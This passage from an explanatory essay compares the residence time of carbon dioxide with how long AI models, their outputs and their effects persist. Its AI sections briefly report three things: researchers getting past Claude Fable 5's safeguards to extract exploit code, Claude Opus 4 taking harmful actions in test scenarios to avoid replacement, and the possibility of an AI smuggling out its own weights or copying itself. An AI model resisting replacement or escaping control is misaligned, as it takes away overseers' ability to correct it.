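| Total left in the air | 67.8 | 40.9 | 23.5 |

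In the models, an average of 25% of the pulse remains in the atmosphere after 1,000 years, with a range of plus or minus 9 percentage points. By then the ocean has absorbed 59% and the land 16%.

No single τ can reproduce this curve. Under the formula, the excess falls to half after 45 years and to 37% after about 165. If carbon dioxide decayed exponentially, as CFC-11 does, but with a residence time of 165 years, 10% would be left after 380 years, whereas the formula gives 30%. Dividing the remaining excess by its current rate of decline gives an apparent lifetime of 14 years just after the pulse, 53 years a decade later, about 435 years after a century and more than 5,000 after a millennium.

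Committed exposure has no single value for carbon dioxide either. A tonne of CFC-11 produces 52 tonne-years in total, because its residence time is 52 years. A tonne of carbon dioxide also produces about 52 tonne-years in its first century, but the sum reaches 310 after a thousand years and is still growing. Any comparison between carbon dioxide and another greenhouse gas therefore depends on how many years it covers. Governments usually choose 100 years, a choice for which Joos and colleagues see no scientific basis.

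The constant term, 0.2173, is the share that hardly changes within 1,000 years, the period to which the formula applies. Carbonate and silicate rock remove most of it afterwards, so using the formula for the year 100,000 would give 22%, while models that include the rocks give about 5%. The three time constants were chosen to fit the curve, so the 37-year term doesn't represent the land and the 394-year term doesn't represent the deep ocean.

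The curve also depends on what else people emit. One of the models simulated the same pulse under several future emissions scenarios. In the highest, where the concentration and global temperature keep rising, more than 80% of the pulse was still in the air after 1,000 years.

### The claim that the excess disappears within five years

Stallinga argues that carbon dioxide's adjustment time can't be longer than its residence time, and so can't exceed about five years. His model has two boxes, the air and a single sink. Each loses a fixed fraction of its carbon to the other every year. If carbon stays τ_a years in the air and τ_s years in the sink, the air approaches its new balance with a time constant τ given by

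1/τ = 1/τ_a + 1/τ_s

If carbon dioxide spends 10 years in the air and 100 in the sink, for example, the adjustment time τ is 9.1 years, because the return flow from the sink shortens the adjustment. Stallinga concludes that nearly 90% of the carbon dioxide people have emitted has already left the air, and that most of the rise since pre-industrial times is natural.

The algebra is correct for two boxes, but the argument fails because it treats everything outside the air as one well-mixed sink. In a simple example with three boxes, the air and the ocean's surface layer hold equal amounts of carbon, and each passes a fifth of its carbon to the other every year, so carbon stays in the air for 5 years on average. The surface layer also loses 1% of its carbon each year to a deep ocean so large that hardly any returns. If 100 tonnes are added to the air, Stallinga's formula works for the first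 few years, and the addition approaches an even split between air and surface layer with a time constant of 2.5 years. After that, only 1% of the 50 tonnes in the surface layer sinks each year, which is half a tonne out of the 100. The excess therefore declines with a time constant of about 200 years, even though every flow is still a fixed fraction of the box it leaves.

The 5-year residence time describes a single visit to the air, but atoms in the example make repeated visits, and the climate responds to all of them. An atom in the surface layer has a 20 in 21 chance of returning to the air and a 1 in 21 chance of sinking. On average, it therefore makes 21 visits of 5 years each, for a total of 105 years in the air.

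Stallinga leaves models with more boxes to later work, but he claims that no return flow can slow an adjustment, whatever the kinetics. The example contradicts this. Methane contradicts his broader claim about the two times, because its adjustment time exceeds its residence time even without a second box.

His other doubtful assumption is that the sink releases carbon in proportion to how much it holds. On that basis he treats natural and human carbon dioxide as two separate populations, like red and yellow balls that never affect each other. In seawater the two do affect each other, because both need the same carbonate ions. If R is 10 and the surface layer holds as much carbon as the air, about half of any labelled molecules would end up in the water, but only 9% of the extra carbon would. Radiocarbon from nuclear tests is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the extra carbon. Stallinga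 fits the radiocarbon decline with a time constant of 14 years. But as Köhler and colleagues explain, the proportion of radiocarbon in the air responds to every swap of molecules, and fossil carbon dioxide, which contains none, dilutes it further.

One of Stallinga's scenarios is hard to reconcile with the ice-core record. If the sink holds 50 times as much carbon as the air, his model implies a net natural release of 207 billion tonnes a year in pre-industrial times, which would have raised the concentration by about 25 ppm a year. Air bubbles in ice cores show that the concentration stayed near 280 ppm for many centuries, and the ice-core record matches direct measurements where the two overlap. Stallinga treats the mismatch between his model and the ice cores as evidence that the concentration was never stable at 280 ppm.

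Scientists had already answered the same reasoning in earlier papers. In 2017 Hermann Harde attributed only 4.3% of the carbon dioxide in the air to human emissions. Köhler and colleagues replied that even the simplest usable model needs separate equations for the air and the surface ocean, including the Revelle factor, and a deep-ocean box for periods longer than centuries. In *The Independence of Global Warming on Residence Time of CO2*, Cawley recounts that he wrote a rebuttal of a similar paper in 2011 because he could find no peer-reviewed rebuttal; the point had seemed too obvious to publish. Stallinga objects that Cawley's formula would have carbon dioxide flowing out of an empty atmosphere. It would, but the formula is a straight-line approximation that only has to hold near today's concentration.

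Koutsoyiannis (2024), in *The superiority of refined reservoir routing (RRR) in modelling atmospheric carbon dioxide*, reports that his model with several compartments agrees with his earlier short estimate and not with the IPCC. A model with more compartments can give a short time if carbon moves between them quickly enough, so the number of compartments doesn't settle the dispute. The better test is where the carbon has gone. Köhler and colleagues count 518 billion tonnes of carbon emitted between 1750 and 2010, including emissions from cleared land. The air gained 238 billion tonnes, or 46% of the total emitted. The ocean took up about 150 billion, and they assign the remaining 130 billion to the land. On Harde's figures, only 7% of the emissions would still be in the air, and the ocean and land would have to hold some 200 billion tonnes more human-emitted carbon than this accounting finds.

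The land figure is calculated by subtracting the other figures from the total, so it carries their errors. Even so, it is clear that the ocean and land together absorbed carbon over the whole period, so they can't have been the net source of the rise in atmospheric carbon.

### Temperature after emissions stop

If carbon dioxide emissions stopped completely, the concentration in the air would start to fall at once, but the temperature would stay roughly level for centuries because two effects nearly cancel. The ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, leaving less in the air to trap heat. But the ocean also absorbs heat, which holds back warming at the surface, and it would absorb less as its deeper water warmed.

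The pulse experiment by Joos and colleagues shows how this works. The table's fourth column gives the warming that would eventually follow if the extra heating stayed at that year's level, assuming 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The last column gives the warming in the models.

| Years after the pulse | Share still in the air | Extra heating (W/m²) | Eventual warming at that level (°C) | Warming so far (°C) |
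|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

By year 20 the surface has warmed by less than two thirds of the amount in the fourth column, because the ocean is still taking up heat. Over the next 980 years the excess carbon dioxide falls by about 60%, but the warming falls by only about a quarter. The estimates for individual years are uncertain, particularly at year 100, when the range is 0.02 to 0.34 °C. Some of the more detailed models produce natural temperature swings larger than the effect of the pulse.

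Warming from a carbon dioxide emission builds up much faster than it fades. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, combined results from carbon-cycle and climate models and found that a single emission causes its greatest warming after a median of 10.1 years, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. People alive today would therefore feel most of the benefit of avoiding an emission.

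In 2009 Solomon and three colleagues concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would be largely irreversible for 1,000 years after emissions stopped. A 2020 comparison of 18 models, the Zero Emissions Commitment Model Intercomparison Project, looked more closely at the first decades. In its main experiment, simulated emissions stopped after 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon had been released. Fifty years later the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07 °C, with individual models ranging from −0.36 to +0.29 °C. The best single estimate is therefore that the temperature stays about level, though another quarter of a degree of warming is possible.

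These results apply to carbon dioxide alone. If people also stopped emitting everything else, the loss of cooling sulphate would warm the planet, and the decline of methane over the next few decades would cool it.

### Sea level and the acidity of the ocean

Sea level keeps rising after the temperature levels off, because water expands as it warms and heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean. In the pulse experiment, expansion alone raises the sea by 0.9 cm after 20 years, 1.8 cm after 100 and 4.6 cm after 1,000. Most of the rise happens after the first century, while the surface is slowly cooling. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1 to 8 cm at year 1,000.

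Those figures leave out melting ice, which will probably contribute more in the long run. Large ice sheets take thousands of years to adjust to a warmer climate. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projects a total sea-level rise of 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years if warming stays at 1.5 °C, and 2 to 6 metres if it stays at 2 °C. The sea could therefore keep rising around coastal cities for many centuries after the temperature stabilises.

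The ocean also becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which harms corals and animals that build shells. The absorbed carbon has moved from the air into the water, much as rain moves lead from the air into soil. The surface water starts to recover when the concentration in the air falls, but the deep water keeps acidifying for centuries as carbon mixes downward. Its recovery then depends on the slow reaction with carbonate.

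### Removing carbon dioxide deliberately

People can add sinks by planting forests, spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide, or building machines that capture the gas from the air and pump it underground. In the one-box equation, removing X tonnes a year has the same effect as lowering emissions, E, by X. Removal can offset emissions that are hard to stop, such as those from farming or aviation. Once it exceeds the remaining emissions, it lowers the burden faster than the natural sinks would alone.

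Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide has roughly the opposite effect of emitting one, so the response function applies with the sign changed. Removing 7.8 billion tonnes lowers the concentration by 1 ppm at first. The ocean and land then release some of their carbon, or absorb less, and after a century the concentration is about 0.4 ppm lower than it would otherwise have been. To make it 1 ppm lower after a century, people would have to remove about 19 billion tonnes.

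The effect on temperature lasts longer, for the same reason that warming does. The pulse of 367 billion tonnes warmed the surface by 0.19 °C after 20 years and 0.18 °C after 100. Removing the same amount should cool it by about as much for about as long. Cooling of 0.1 °C would therefore require removing roughly 190 billion tonnes, on top of the amount needed to cancel continuing emissions.

Current removal is far smaller, at about 2 billion tonnes a year in the early 2020s, nearly all of it from planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, such as air capture and burning plant matter while storing the carbon dioxide, removed only about 1.3 million tonnes a year. At that rate, removing 190 billion tonnes would take nearly 150,000 years, about as long as the recovery from the geological release. Scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goals typically involve removing 7 to 9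 billion tonnes a year by mid-century, along with deep cuts in emissions. At 8 billion tonnes a year, with no emissions left to offset, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C would take about 24 years.

Where the carbon is stored matters as well as the rate. A forest is a bank, like old insulating foam, because what it stores can still escape, in this case through fire, disease or logging. If a store loses 1% of its carbon a year, 37% is left after a century. Carbon that has turned into rock is far more secure, because it has already reached the slowest of the natural sinks.

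Removing carbon dioxide from the air would undo some harms much more quickly than others. The surface would begin to cool within years, and the surface ocean would become less acidic as the concentration in the air fell. The deep ocean would keep its extra heat and acidity for centuries, so the sea-level rise caused by water expanding as it warmed would reverse slowly. Ice sheets are even harder to restore. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, and it can keep shrinking at a temperature that would not have started the melting. Regrowing it might require a colder climate than the one in which it was stable before.

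## How long AI models remain available and in use

A developer can end access to an AI model within hours if the model runs only on servers the developer controls, but nobody can recall a model whose files are already public. Assigning a residence time to either kind requires first deciding what is accumulating, which could be the models themselves, the material they produce, or the lasting changes their use causes in people and institutions. As with a pollutant, a residence time is meaningful for each of these only if it has a source, a sink and some link to harm.

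| Stock | Source | Possible sinks | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Training, release and copying | Withdrawal, deletion, disuse | People misuse a model, or it acts in ways nobody intended |
| Outputs | Running a model | Deletion, correction, replacement | People or programs rely on faulty material |
| Effects | Use of models and their outputs | Repair, relearning, new habits | The change is itself the harm |

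None of the works discussed below compares AI models with pollutants, and the analogy is imperfect. A tonne of sulphur dioxide does about as much damage as any other tonne in the same place, but one copy of a model may sit unused on a disk while another answers millions of people a day. Availability (whether people can run a model) therefore has to be tracked separately from use (how much they run it).

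### Planned retirements of hosted models

Users of a hosted model never hold its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. They send requests to servers that the developer controls or contracts, and when those servers stop accepting requests for the model, every user loses access to it. Developers usually give notice first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promises at least six months for its main models and three for specialised versions. It may withdraw previews with about two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

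The table lists some recent and scheduled model retirements from the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses the models. Each model's age is counted from the date in its full name, which is close to its release date.

| Model | Notice | Access ends | Age at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 189 days | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 days | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
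| Claude Opus 4 | 62 days | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 days | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 183 days | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 92 days | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

The seven Claude models that Anthropic retired between January and August 2026 were 16 months old on average when removed, which is one measure of their residence time. Another measure divides the number of working models by the rate of removal. Anthropic had 17 working models in October 2026 and was due to retire eight over the calendar year, which gives about 25 months. The second figure is higher because Anthropic has been launching models faster than it retires them.

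Hosted models are also retired at more similar ages than molecules leave the atmosphere. If every model lasted exactly 16 months and launches stopped, the last one would be gone 16 months later, whereas exponential decay with the same average lifetime would leave 37% of them at that point. In practice, old models would probably stay longer, because the sink (retirement) depends partly on the source (new launches). Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, since the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. A ban on new models would remove that reason to retire old ones.

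A model can also be retired from different services at different times. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and it stays in the API until January 2027. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list different retirement periods for two other models in ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, with no API changes. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. Some developers may be able to keep a model running after its official shutdown by buying dedicated capacity from OpenAI.

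Companies can also postpone a model's shutdown. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, listed one speech model for shutdown on 23 July 2026, but OpenAI's later schedule gives 6 January 2027.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a hosted model became unavailable without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a US government order, effective immediately, barring foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

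Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the US government's order an escalation in its use of export controls. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the suspension began.

This removal was extremely fast for a model that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people were using, but it is less clear that it removed the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

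Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the suspension was like closing one factory while its neighbours kept emitting the same gas. Meanwhile, the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so the model was harder to misuse in that way when it returned on 1 July.

### Retired models whose weights still exist

Ending access to a model doesn't delete its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to be able to make old models available again. It also cited the interests of users and researchers, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and a safety problem. In fictional test scenarios,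 Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the pledge went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after paying users complained. A retirement date therefore marks the end of general access, which the company can restore as long as the model file survives.

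Stored weights can also be stolen. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic should break its pledge to preserve model weights if it ever has to shut down a severely dangerous model, because an outsider could steal the weights or an AI system could smuggle them out. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly about a week after its release. After a theft or leak, the developer can no longer end access to the model by switching off its own servers.

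### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The file works without contacting the model's developer, so existing copies still run if the developer changes the licence or deletes the web page. The main source of these files is Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads made from the site between June 2020 and August 2025.

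Copies of a model soon spread beyond the original page. Other people repackage it for particular programs, often by quantising it (storing each number with fewer bits) so that it runs on a smaller computer. Three organisations that specialise in this, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Users also fine-tune models, training them further for a particular purpose, which produces new files that contain most of what the original learned. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on its servers along with their base model, but versions derived from an open-weight model don't depend on the original remaining available.

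Nobody has a complete list of these descendants. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a commercial platform that runs models for its customers. Of the 9,174 models in the platform's records, 5,252 were private, including versions that users had fine-tuned. Other copies are embedded in software. Longpre and colleagues mention that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, automatically downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test new code, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

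Publishers have tried to withdraw models, with little effect on their availability. In April 2024, a Microsoft team took down its model WizardLM-2 shortly after release because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output, but users had already copied the weights and soon reposted them. That August, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page, including the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Programs that downloaded the file from that page needed a new address, which other users supplied.

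The download figures are consistent with this. Among models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues rank one named stable-diffusion-v1-5 second, with 2.4% of downloads, and an "archive" version fifth, with 1.1%. The two together had a larger share than the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Longpre and colleagues don't say why a three-year-old model appears among the new ones, but it was probably re-uploaded after Runway deleted the original.

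A takedown has to come very early to prevent much copying. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that total downloads of several DeepSeek models rose steeply at launch and then started to level off. The same type of curve fitted other developers' models less well. If downloads approached their final total with a time constant of 30 days, a takedown on day 30 would prevent 37% of all downloads, and one on day 90 would prevent only 5%.

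Copies disappear as people clear their disks and replace their computers. If half the remaining copies vanished each year and nobody made new ones, 1,000 copies would dwindle to one in about 10 years, and a million would in about 20. But the assumption that nobody makes new ones is weak, because someone with a single surviving copy can replace all the lost ones in an afternoon, and a model able to copy itself wouldn't need a person to do it.

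### How fast people stop using a model

If people stop using a model, most of its harm may stop too, even though copies remain. Disuse would then work as a sink. The most careful measurements of disuse track models used in scientific research. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. A language model classified 22,504 of those papers as having used a model in their methods rather than only mentioning it.

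A model's use typically rises for a few years, peaks and then falls. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak level, and finds that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later year of release. At that rate, models released three years later have lifespans less than half as long.

The published curves also give a rough estimate of how fast use declines after the peak. Trišović fits a parabola to each group of models, with use measured relative to its peak. If the parabola has curvature b and a peak of 1, use falls to half that level √(0.5/b) years later.

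| Year of release | Age at peak use | Curvature, b | Time from peak to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years | 0.06 | 2.9 years |
| 2021 | 2.9 years | 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 2023 | 1.5 years | 0.45 | 1.1 years |

For recent models, scientific use halves in roughly a year once it has peaked. The figure for models released in 2023 is the least certain, because it comes from a parabola fitted to only three annual counts, 2023 to 2025, and a parabola fits any three such points exactly. The shortening itself looks more reliable, since Trišović still finds it after excluding models with short records. Some use also goes uncounted, because researchers stop citing a model once it has become a standard part of their tools.

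Commercial use seems to change faster. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It finds that most groups of new users leave a model quickly while a few stay for a long time, and that no small open model stays on top for long. These figures leave out people who run models on their own computers, which is especially common with small models, so they can't show how much a model is still used after it drops out of OpenRouter's rankings. Nixon and colleagues also found that the most popular models on their platform changed between April 2025 and April 2026.

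GPT-4o shows how much a model's time in use can depend on its developer. It was the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025, but by late January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If nearly everyone had used it at the start, use fell by a factor of 1,000 in 25 weeks, which implies a time constant of less than four weeks. Most people stopped using it because OpenAI had changed the default and offered the old model only to paying customers, not because they had tired of it. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, the remaining 0.1% amounted to hundreds of thousands of people.

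### Why availability doesn't fall with use

Trišović found that researchers abandoned open-weight models about as fast as closed ones, after accounting for year of release. This was true even though anyone who had saved the open weights could have run them indefinitely.

Download counts also show that old models remain available for years. On Hugging Face, models from before 2023 still receive a disproportionate share of raw downloads, mostly from outdated software that loads them automatically. Longpre and colleagues consider these downloads a poor measure of use and count only those within a year of a model's creation. The raw counts are the relevant ones for availability because they include later downloads of older files.

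Abandoned models can also come back. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) compared successive snapshots of the site's 1,000 most popular models and found that about half changed from one to the next. Many that dropped out later returned, far more than on NPM, the main registry of JavaScript software. Disuse is therefore less permanent than the removal of CFC-11 from the atmosphere, which happens when sunlight breaks up its molecules.

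How much a fall in use reduces harm depends on the kind of harm. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of people who ask it, so the damage falls as they move to something else. If a model can help one determined person break into a hospital's network, even a 99% fall in use may do little to reduce the risk, because that person could be among the remaining users. An attacker would often prefer a newer and more capable model, but not if the old one has weaker safeguards. *State of AI* suggests that people choose open models for role-play partly because their content filters are looser. Role-play accounts for about half of the open-model use it measured.

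Hardware limits people's ability to run a model more than their ability to obtain it. The average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, because a few large models pull up the average. Many people could store a trillion-parameter model but couldn't run it at a useful speed. That obstacle shrinks as computers improve and as the repackaging groups find ways to compress the files.

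### Stored weights and CFC banks

Model weights that nobody is running resemble a CFC bank because they have no effect now but could be released later. However, a CFC bank shrinks as it leaks, which limits the harm it can still cause. Copying or running a model leaves the file intact, so the bank, K, stays the same however large the release fraction, r, is.

In the one-box model, if people take up an old AI model at a steady rate rK and each uses it for an average time τ, the number of users settles at rτK. For example, if 1,000 people a year rediscover a model and use it for six months each, it keeps 500 users indefinitely. Lead that wind lifts from soil follows the same formula, except that the lead in the soil eventually declines.

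In other respects, weights are easier to manage than CFCs. Foam leaks CFCs on its own, but stored weights have no effect until someone runs them, so a careful owner can keep r at zero. While one company holds all the copies, it can also delete them and bring K to zero in a day, which was never possible for CFC-11.

Publishing a model reverses that advantage. Destroying half the CFC-11 bank in 2020 would have saved about five years. But if copies of a public model halve each year, as in the example above, deleting half of them would bring forward the loss of the last copy by just one year, and only if nobody made another copy in the meantime.

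## How long AI-generated text, images and code persist

Withdrawing an AI model does not remove what it has already produced. An article on a website, a figure in a journal or a line of code in a program stays until someone deletes, corrects, retracts or replaces it, and copies may survive elsewhere even then. Outputs therefore have their own residence times, which researchers have measured for web pages, social media posts and flaws in software.

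### How fast web pages disappear

The web works as a reservoir, with new pages flowing in and deleted pages flowing out. For the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, checked nearly a million addresses recorded between 2013 and 2023 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 had gone. If the loss was exponential, 62% remaining after ten years gives

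τ = 10/ln(1/0.62) ≈ 21 years

The other years in the study show that the loss wasn't exponential. Common Crawl collected most of the samples in spring, so the ages below include the half year from then until October.

| Year of the sample | Age when checked | Pages gone | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% | 6 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 10 years |
| 2018 | 5.5 years | 31% | 15 years |
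| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 22 years |

The last column rises because many pages vanish early and those that remain tend to last. It would be constant if every page had the same chance of vanishing each year. No single τ therefore describes the web, just as none describes carbon dioxide. Something besides age also affects survival, since the pages from 2017 had survived better than those from 2018 or 2019.

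The study probably overstates how long web text lasts. A snapshot of the web catches few of the pages that last only days or weeks, so a newly published page is likely to disappear sooner than the table suggests. The study also counted a page as surviving if its address still worked, even if new text had replaced the old.

Social media posts disappear much faster at first. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly 5 million Twitter posts in 2023 and found that 10% were gone within a week and 15% within a month. The loss slowed after the first week, since at that week's rate 36% would have gone in a month. About 6% of the posts disappeared and then came back, often because the account had temporarily gone private or been suspended.

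### Copies in archives and training data

Deleting a page doesn't delete the copies that archives have made of it. Common Crawl published 71 scans of the web between January 2019 and August 2026, about one every 40 days, containing 195 billion page captures. A page that is online for an hour will probably be missed, but one that stays up for a year could be captured by any of several scans. AI developers filter the archive into training datasets, other developers copy those datasets, and the models trained on them retain some of the text's content.

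An archive, like the stored weights of a retired model, is a bank that doesn't shrink when people use it. The 21-year figure therefore applies only to readers who visit the original address. For a model in training, the relevant lifetime is the dataset's, which can last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Some image datasets store links instead of files. LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators, lists the web addresses and captions of more than 5 billion images. If a website deletes an image, later downloads of the dataset will not include it, but copies downloaded earlier still will. Faulty AI-generated images would gradually drop out of new downloads as their links broke, while errors in archived text would remain.

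### How much of the web AI now writes

The share of AI text depends heavily on whether researchers count new pages or all pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of new websites were fully or partly AI-written by mid-2025, up from essentially none before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The researchers ran monthly samples of English-language sites from the Internet Archive through a commercial detector, Pangram v3, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

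Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate for all web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and concluded that about 24% of pages online in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 between early 2023 and early 2025.

New pages are the emissions in this comparison and existing pages are the burden, so the second share should lag behind the first. In a web of constant size where pages last τ years, the AI share of existing pages, s, changes at the rate

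ds/dt = (a − s)/τ

where a is the AI share of new pages. With a at 35% and τ at 21 years, s could rise by at most 1.7 points a year. It is actually rising almost five times as fast. Part of the reason may be that the AI share of new pages is now well above 35%, but even if AI wrote every new page, a 21-year turnover would add less than 5 points a year. Text on the web must therefore turn over faster than page addresses do, presumably because site owners rewrite old pages with AI, or else Common Crawl visits new pages disproportionately often.

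AI text is most common on commercial sites and on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu. The share was 11.6% among the few hundred most central sites and 27.5% in the least central group, which includes local businesses and personal sites.

All of these figures depend on detectors that make many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured the false alarms on pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In benchmark tests it caught 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. If a detector flags a share r of all pages, catches a share c of AI text and wrongly flags a share f of human text, the true AI share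 is

(r − f)/(c − f)

Visokay and colleagues apply a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for English and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged only 2. This supports their decision to treat the open detector's flags on old pages as errors.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower estimate from nearly the same data. It also applied the open Pangram detector to Common Crawl pages, all in English, and found signs of AI on about 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages alone is 33%. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but if its detector caught 72% of AI text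 and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.5% of human text, the corrected estimate would still be only 8% to 14%. Different thresholds for flagging a page may explain much of the remaining gap.

The estimates for new text agree better. Pew Research Center found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues found using a different method. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those aren't a random sample.

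### Training models on the output of earlier models

Developers train models on web text, so AI-written pages feed into later models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeating this over several generations can degrade the models, a process they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because each model undersampled them, and the text then became repetitive and wrong. Given an opening passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round.

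A simple calculation shows why it matters whether new data replace the old. Suppose a "model" only has to estimate an average from T measurements with variance σ². Its estimate has an error variance of σ²/T. It then generates T new values around that estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each model sees only the previous one's output, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after n generations the error variance is

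n σ²/T

If the new values instead join all the earlier ones, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total. Its error then shifts the estimate by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much variance. The total is

(σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times the original if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, and 1.6 times if the data accumulate, even though real measurements then make up only 1% of the accumulated data.

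Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression in 2024, and in their experiments accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and image generators. Archives therefore preserve AI errors but also the older human text that keeps later models from collapsing.

The dispute since then is partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, applies the term when a larger dataset stops improving the model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can have this effect. A model that has stopped improving in this way can still be very good. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and lists accumulating real data among the remedies.

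Experiments at a realistic scale have been more encouraging, though they cover only one round of training on synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that large models improved when trained on the right kind of synthetic text, mixed with natural text in the right proportion. But textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns that the theory predicts. A collapse into nonsense, as in the jackrabbit example, looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. A slower loss of variety is harder to rule out, and Dolezal and colleagues found that the range of meanings in web text had already narrowed as AI text spread.

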